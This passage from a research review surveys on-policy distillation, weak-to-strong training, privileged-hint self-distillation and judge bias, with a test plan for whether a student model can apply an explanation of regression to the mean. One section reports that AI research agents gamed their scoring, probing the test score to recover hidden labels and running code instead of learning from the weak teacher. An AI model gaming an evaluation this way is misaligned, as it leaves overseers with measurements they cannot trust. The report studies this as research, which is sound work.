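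The hacking disappeared when the teacher or the student wrote fresh answers during training, and it didn't appear in the first one to three passes through the fixed set. Olmo 3's two passes are within that range. Variety also reduced the hacking, which got worse when the group used half or a fifth as many prompts for the same number of answers, and milder when they collected two or three answers to every prompt. A team without an oracle can look for hacking by tracking how quickly the student approaches the teacher. With fresh answers, the distance between them followed a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, and hacking coincided with a departure from that line.

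If a teacher commits the gambler's fallacy in nearly every sample, none of these remedies would remove it, because the fresh samples would contain it too. The oracle is also a limited stand-in for the truth. Distance from it measures how closely two models' probabilities agree, so a model that gives sound explanations in unusual words could still be far from the oracle.

### Learning from the difference between two weak models

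The leading developers have no stronger model to copy. Researchers have proposed several substitutes for a stronger teacher, but have tested most of them on tasks that have an answer key. The student may train without seeing the key, but the researchers use it to measure the result.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, build an artificial teacher out of the student's original version and two smaller models, one better than the other. For every possible next token, they combine the models' raw scores:

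teacher = student's original + α × (better small model − worse small model)

They then convert the result into probabilities and use it for on-policy distillation. The subtraction cancels what the small models have in common, including many of their weaknesses. Suppose the next word in an answer to the schools question must be "luck" or "pressure", and "luck" is right. Extra training raises a small model's probability of "luck" from 10 to 25 per cent, so the odds triple from 1:9 to 1:3. If the student starts at 50 per cent and α is 1, the artificial teacher's odds are 3:1, or 75 per cent. The small model still usually picks the wrong word after training, but it has become more likely to pick the right one.

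The student in the experiments was Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off:

| Model | Maths (four tests) | Code (three tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 17.0 | 57.6 |
| 4B model before reinforcement learning | 14.9 | 54.8 |
| 4B models after reinforcement learning | 48.8 | 61.5 |
| Student that copied the trained 4B models | 46.5 | 58.7 |
| Student that learned from the 4B models' change | 51.8 | 60.9 |
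| Student that learned from the gap between 4B and 0.6B models | 23.0 | 58.8 |

The largest gain came from models that were "weak" only in size and were far better at maths than the student. The last row is the fairer test of learning from weaker models, with gains of 6 points in maths and about 1 in code. A third version contrasted a 4B model given a correct hint with the same model given a wrong one. This also improved the student, but it requires a reference solution.

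Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, tested a student model that was stronger than its teacher. The student, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, scored 56.7 on AIME 2024. Training it to imitate a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher that scored 51.3 lowered its score to about 50. Having it learn only from what reinforcement learning had changed in the teacher raised its score to 63.1. The same method raised Qwen3-1.7B from 48.3 to 58.3 in about four hours on eight GPUs, not counting the teacher's own training.

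Their mathematics also shows what the method would do for explanations. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength β raises the probability of an answer with reward *r* in proportion to e^(*r*/β). For any answer to a given prompt, therefore,

log (probability after / probability before) = *r*/β − constant.

Together, the two versions of the small model encode the reward used to train it. That reward came from an answer key for maths, but it would have to come from a judge for the schools question. The small model would then pass the judge's blind spots on to the student.

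In November, Hou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision*, compared the method of Yu and colleagues with ordinary on-policy distillation and got mixed results. With 16 attempts at each competition problem, a student distilled from R1 solved 72.8 per cent with either method, while a Qwen3 student solved 57.8 per cent with Yu and colleagues' method and 53.2 with the ordinary one. A Llama student trained to answer questions, or to abstain when it couldn't, fell from 54.2 per cent exact answers before training to 3.4 after, partly because of a formatting fault. All three papers tested their methods on answers that a program or an answer key could check.

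### A copy of the student with a hint

A copy of the student can also replace a stronger teacher if the copy gets a hint, which is information the student won't have when deployed. The copy scores the tokens the student writes, and the student learns to write as if it had seen the hint.

Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Didactic to Constructive*, used expert solutions as hints. Such solutions are scarce and cost $1,000 or more each for the hardest problems. Training on them directly makes reasoning models worse because experts leave out steps that a human reader can fill in. Mendes and colleagues therefore had the student write a fuller solution together with a copy of itself that could see the expert solution. The student proposed each token, and the copy substituted its own if it assigned the proposed token too low a probability.

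Because the copy is given the answer, it may still reach it through a step that doesn't follow. To counter this, the group made a second copy that was given only the expert's intermediate results, without the reasoning between them. Training moved the student towards the copy with the full solution and away from the copy with only the intermediate results. For the schools question, those results might be "luck", "selection" and "back towards average". A copy given only these would tend to write the terms-only answer, so this method might discourage that failure.

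The group trained a reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, on 669 olympiad proofs, which are hard to verify because they have no final answer to compare with a key. It reported a 15 per cent gain on olympiad problems with answer keys when the model could make many attempts, but did not grade any proofs.

A rubric can also serve as the hint. *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) tested this on HealthBench's open-ended health questions, the closest task to explanation in these experiments. Students from two model families did better when the copy saw a rubric than when it saw a reference answer. They also did better than students trained with reinforcement learning on rubric scores. Before training, the rubric caused 1.7 times as much per-token divergence in the copy's probabilities as a reference answer did. That gives the student a stronger training signal, though not necessarily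 a better one. HealthBench also grades answers with rubrics, which probably favours the student whose copy saw a rubric.

Hints share the main weakness of answer-conditioned traces. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) links this weakness to older work on the "imitation gap", which arises when a student copies a teacher that has information the student lacks.

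Researchers also disagree about what the hint contributes. Earlier studies used hints that were verified or came straight from the answer key. *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information* (2026) argues that hints don't need to be verified, although it found only modest gains when the training material came from the base model itself. *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (2026) argues that teachers given hints act as "thinking switches", changing how the student reasons without adding to its knowledge. If that is right, a hint could bring out an understanding of selection that the student already has, but couldn't give it one.

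### Labels that fit together

A model may also be able to sort good explanations from bad ones without any outside help. In 2025, Wen, Ankner and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, had a pretrained model label a whole dataset, for instance by marking each answer as true or false, and searched for the set of labels that fitted together best. Their score for a set of labels is a weighted sum of two parts:

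- **Mutual predictability.** The model predicts each label from all the others, and the log probabilities are added up: Σᵢ log *P*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, all other labelled examples).
- **Consistency.** Simple rules forbid contradictions, such as marking two different answers to one maths problem as correct.

The search changes one label at a time and mostly keeps changes that raise the score. The model then trains on the final labels. On three tasks, this matched training on the datasets' own labels and beat training on crowd workers' labels. Two of the tasks, checking maths solutions and spotting common misconceptions, had hidden answer keys. The third, judging which of two chat answers is more helpful, is hard to verify.

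Anthropic's researchers also used the method to train a reward model and then a chat assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku. A Claude preference model rated this assistant above one trained with human labels. Both assistants came from the same base model, so a bias toward Claude models shouldn't explain the difference. But the comparison measured general helpfulness, not whether explanations were correct.

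The method finds only distinctions that already stand out to the model. It couldn't discover, for example, that somebody likes poems about the sun. For the schools question, it could label a thousand explanations coherently either by whether they name luck as the cause or by whether they give a satisfying story. Its success with common misconceptions suggests that it can pick labels that track truth over other coherent labels, at least on short statements. The method can't yet handle long texts, because many labelled examples have to fit into the prompt at once.

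### Distilling the expert's comments into the judge

Ye and Benton also used distillation, with the judge as the student, when they retrained judges on new expert grades for stories and research plans. In one version, the judge read a story with the expert's written comments as a hint and wrote its own assessment. Ye and Benton discarded assessments that mentioned the comments, then trained the judge to produce the remaining ones from the story alone.

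This worked just as well when the judge never saw the expert's scores. Either way, the student recovered about 80 per cent of the gain from direct expert grading, with roughly 3,000 expert comments at the start and 1,500 more in each later round. An expert on the schools question could therefore write "mentions luck but never says why the lowest schools had more of it" without having to decide whether the explanation deserves 0.4 or 0.6.

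These tasks were hard to verify in both training and testing. But the expert was Opus, so the experiment only simulates the situation of a developer whose best model has no stronger model to learn from, only people.

### Problems that a score can settle

In 2026, Anthropic gave the search for better weak-to-strong methods to AI agents. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, set nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 to work on training a 4-billion-parameter model with labels from a 0.5-billion-parameter one. The measure of success was

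gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (student trained on true labels − weak teacher).

Two researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap between the weak teacher and a student trained on true labels. The agents recovered 0.97 of it in five days, for about $18,000. If the teacher scored 60 and the student trained on true labels scored 80, these results would mean scores of 64.6 and 79.4.

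Wen and colleagues call such a problem "outcome-gradable", because researchers can tell from a test-set score whether a method worked, however strange it is. They contrast it with vaguer research problems that depend on human judgement. They hope that a general solution to weak-to-strong training, found on outcome-gradable problems, would then help with the vaguer ones.

Two of their findings give reason to doubt that this will happen soon. First, the agents exploited the scoring in ways that none of the researchers predicted. Some changed one prediction at a time and watched the score to find the true label. On coding problems, they ran the programs instead of learning from the weak teacher. Second, when the researchers tried one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. The researchers suspect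 they hadn't drawn out the larger model's own judgement well enough. The chat task in this study had true labels, which the researchers only hid. A team working with explanations may have no such labels, and so no way to learn that a method has failed to carry over.

### Can the student use what it explains?

A student model that explains regression to the mean correctly may just be repeating its teacher's sentences. One check is to ask it to use the idea. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested seven models this way on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote a poem that didn't follow it, and then recognised that the words didn't rhyme.

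The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. When they did, they were also asked to write new examples and to edit existing ones, and they failed 40 per cent of each kind of task. The paper gives a failure rate of 0.55 for recognising examples, but it doubles the errors on that task so that guessing scores 1. The actual error rate is about 28 per cent. A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that the doubling inflates the figures, and that people can also define things they can't apply. The second objection matters less here, because a student model that can't apply what it defines is still limited, even if people have the same problem.

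These models were from 2024 and early 2025, but newer work finds similar gaps on some tests. In October, *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compared questions about what a person knows with questions that require using that knowledge, for example to predict what the person will do. Models scored 21 to 72 points lower on the second kind in one benchmark, while in another the gap was at most 8.5 points. Better prompting closed part of the gap, so the models had some of the ability but weren't using it.

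Testing a model on a single new case isn't enough to show that it can apply a concept reliably. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) gave models visual puzzles built around simple concepts, with ten test questions for each puzzle. Qwen3.5-27B got at least one of the ten right on 93 per cent of the puzzles, but all ten right on 23 per cent.

A question about when an explanation would fail is harder to answer from memory. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026), a philosophical account, lists quick ways people test each other's understanding: asking for the principle, posing a counterfactual and setting a difficult case. A student model that understands the schools question should be able to describe a change to the situation that would make the effect disappear.

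The grader should be unrelated to the teacher model. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judge models favour students trained on data from a model related to the judge. The two models can be the same, one can descend from the other, or both can belong to one family. This bias is harder to detect than other known judge biases because the student's text may not obviously show where its training data came from.

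### A test plan for the schools question

The following cases would test whether a student can use its explanation:

| New case | Sound answer | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| The top-scoring schools tend to do worse the next year. Have they become complacent? | Not necessarily. They were luckier than average. | Blames complacency |
| If scores contained no luck, would the lowest-scoring schools still tend to rise? | No | "Yes" |
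| An inspector picks 50 schools in alphabetical order. Should their average rise? | No, because names have nothing to do with luck. | "Yes" |
| Luck causes half the variation in yearly scores. A school is 20 points below average. Where should it be next year? What if the 20 points were a three-year average? | About 10 below, then about 15 below | The same answer twice |
| A town adds lessons at its weakest schools, which gain 12 points. Equally weak schools elsewhere gain 8. Was it all luck? | Probably not. The lessons may account for about 4 points. | "Yes" |

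The last case shows whether the student has learned to answer "luck" to everything. A simulation can confirm the answers to the second, third and fourth cases, even though the explanation has no answer key.

A team could then proceed as follows:

1. Before training, write ten cases for each of 40 concepts, and keep half of the concepts out of the training prompts.
2. Ask the student to explain each concept. Put every case in a new conversation, so that the student can't lean on its own explanation.
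3. Ask the student for a change that would make the effect disappear, and simulate the change where possible.
4. Have at least two experts compare explanations from the student before and after training, with the order random and the formatting removed. Include some by the teacher and some by a person. If the trained student wins 60 of 100 comparisons, its true rate could be anywhere from 50 to 70 per cent, so 400 comparisons are better.
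5. Use a judge from an unrelated family for any further grading, after checking on the experts' sample that it doesn't favour the trained student more than they do.

The combination of results is more useful than any one score:

| Experts' ratings | New cases | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Better | Better on all concepts | The student has learned something general about explaining and applying ideas |
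| Better | Better only on concepts from training | It has learned those concepts |
| Better | No change | It has learned better wording |
| No change, but the judge's ratings rise | No change | The judge favours the teacher's style |

A control student, trained on answers from its own original version as in the letter-counting experiment, would show how much of any change comes from extra training alone. The test cases have to stay out of training throughout, because once a student has practised on the alphabetical inspector, a right answer there no longer shows that it can handle a case it hasn't seen.
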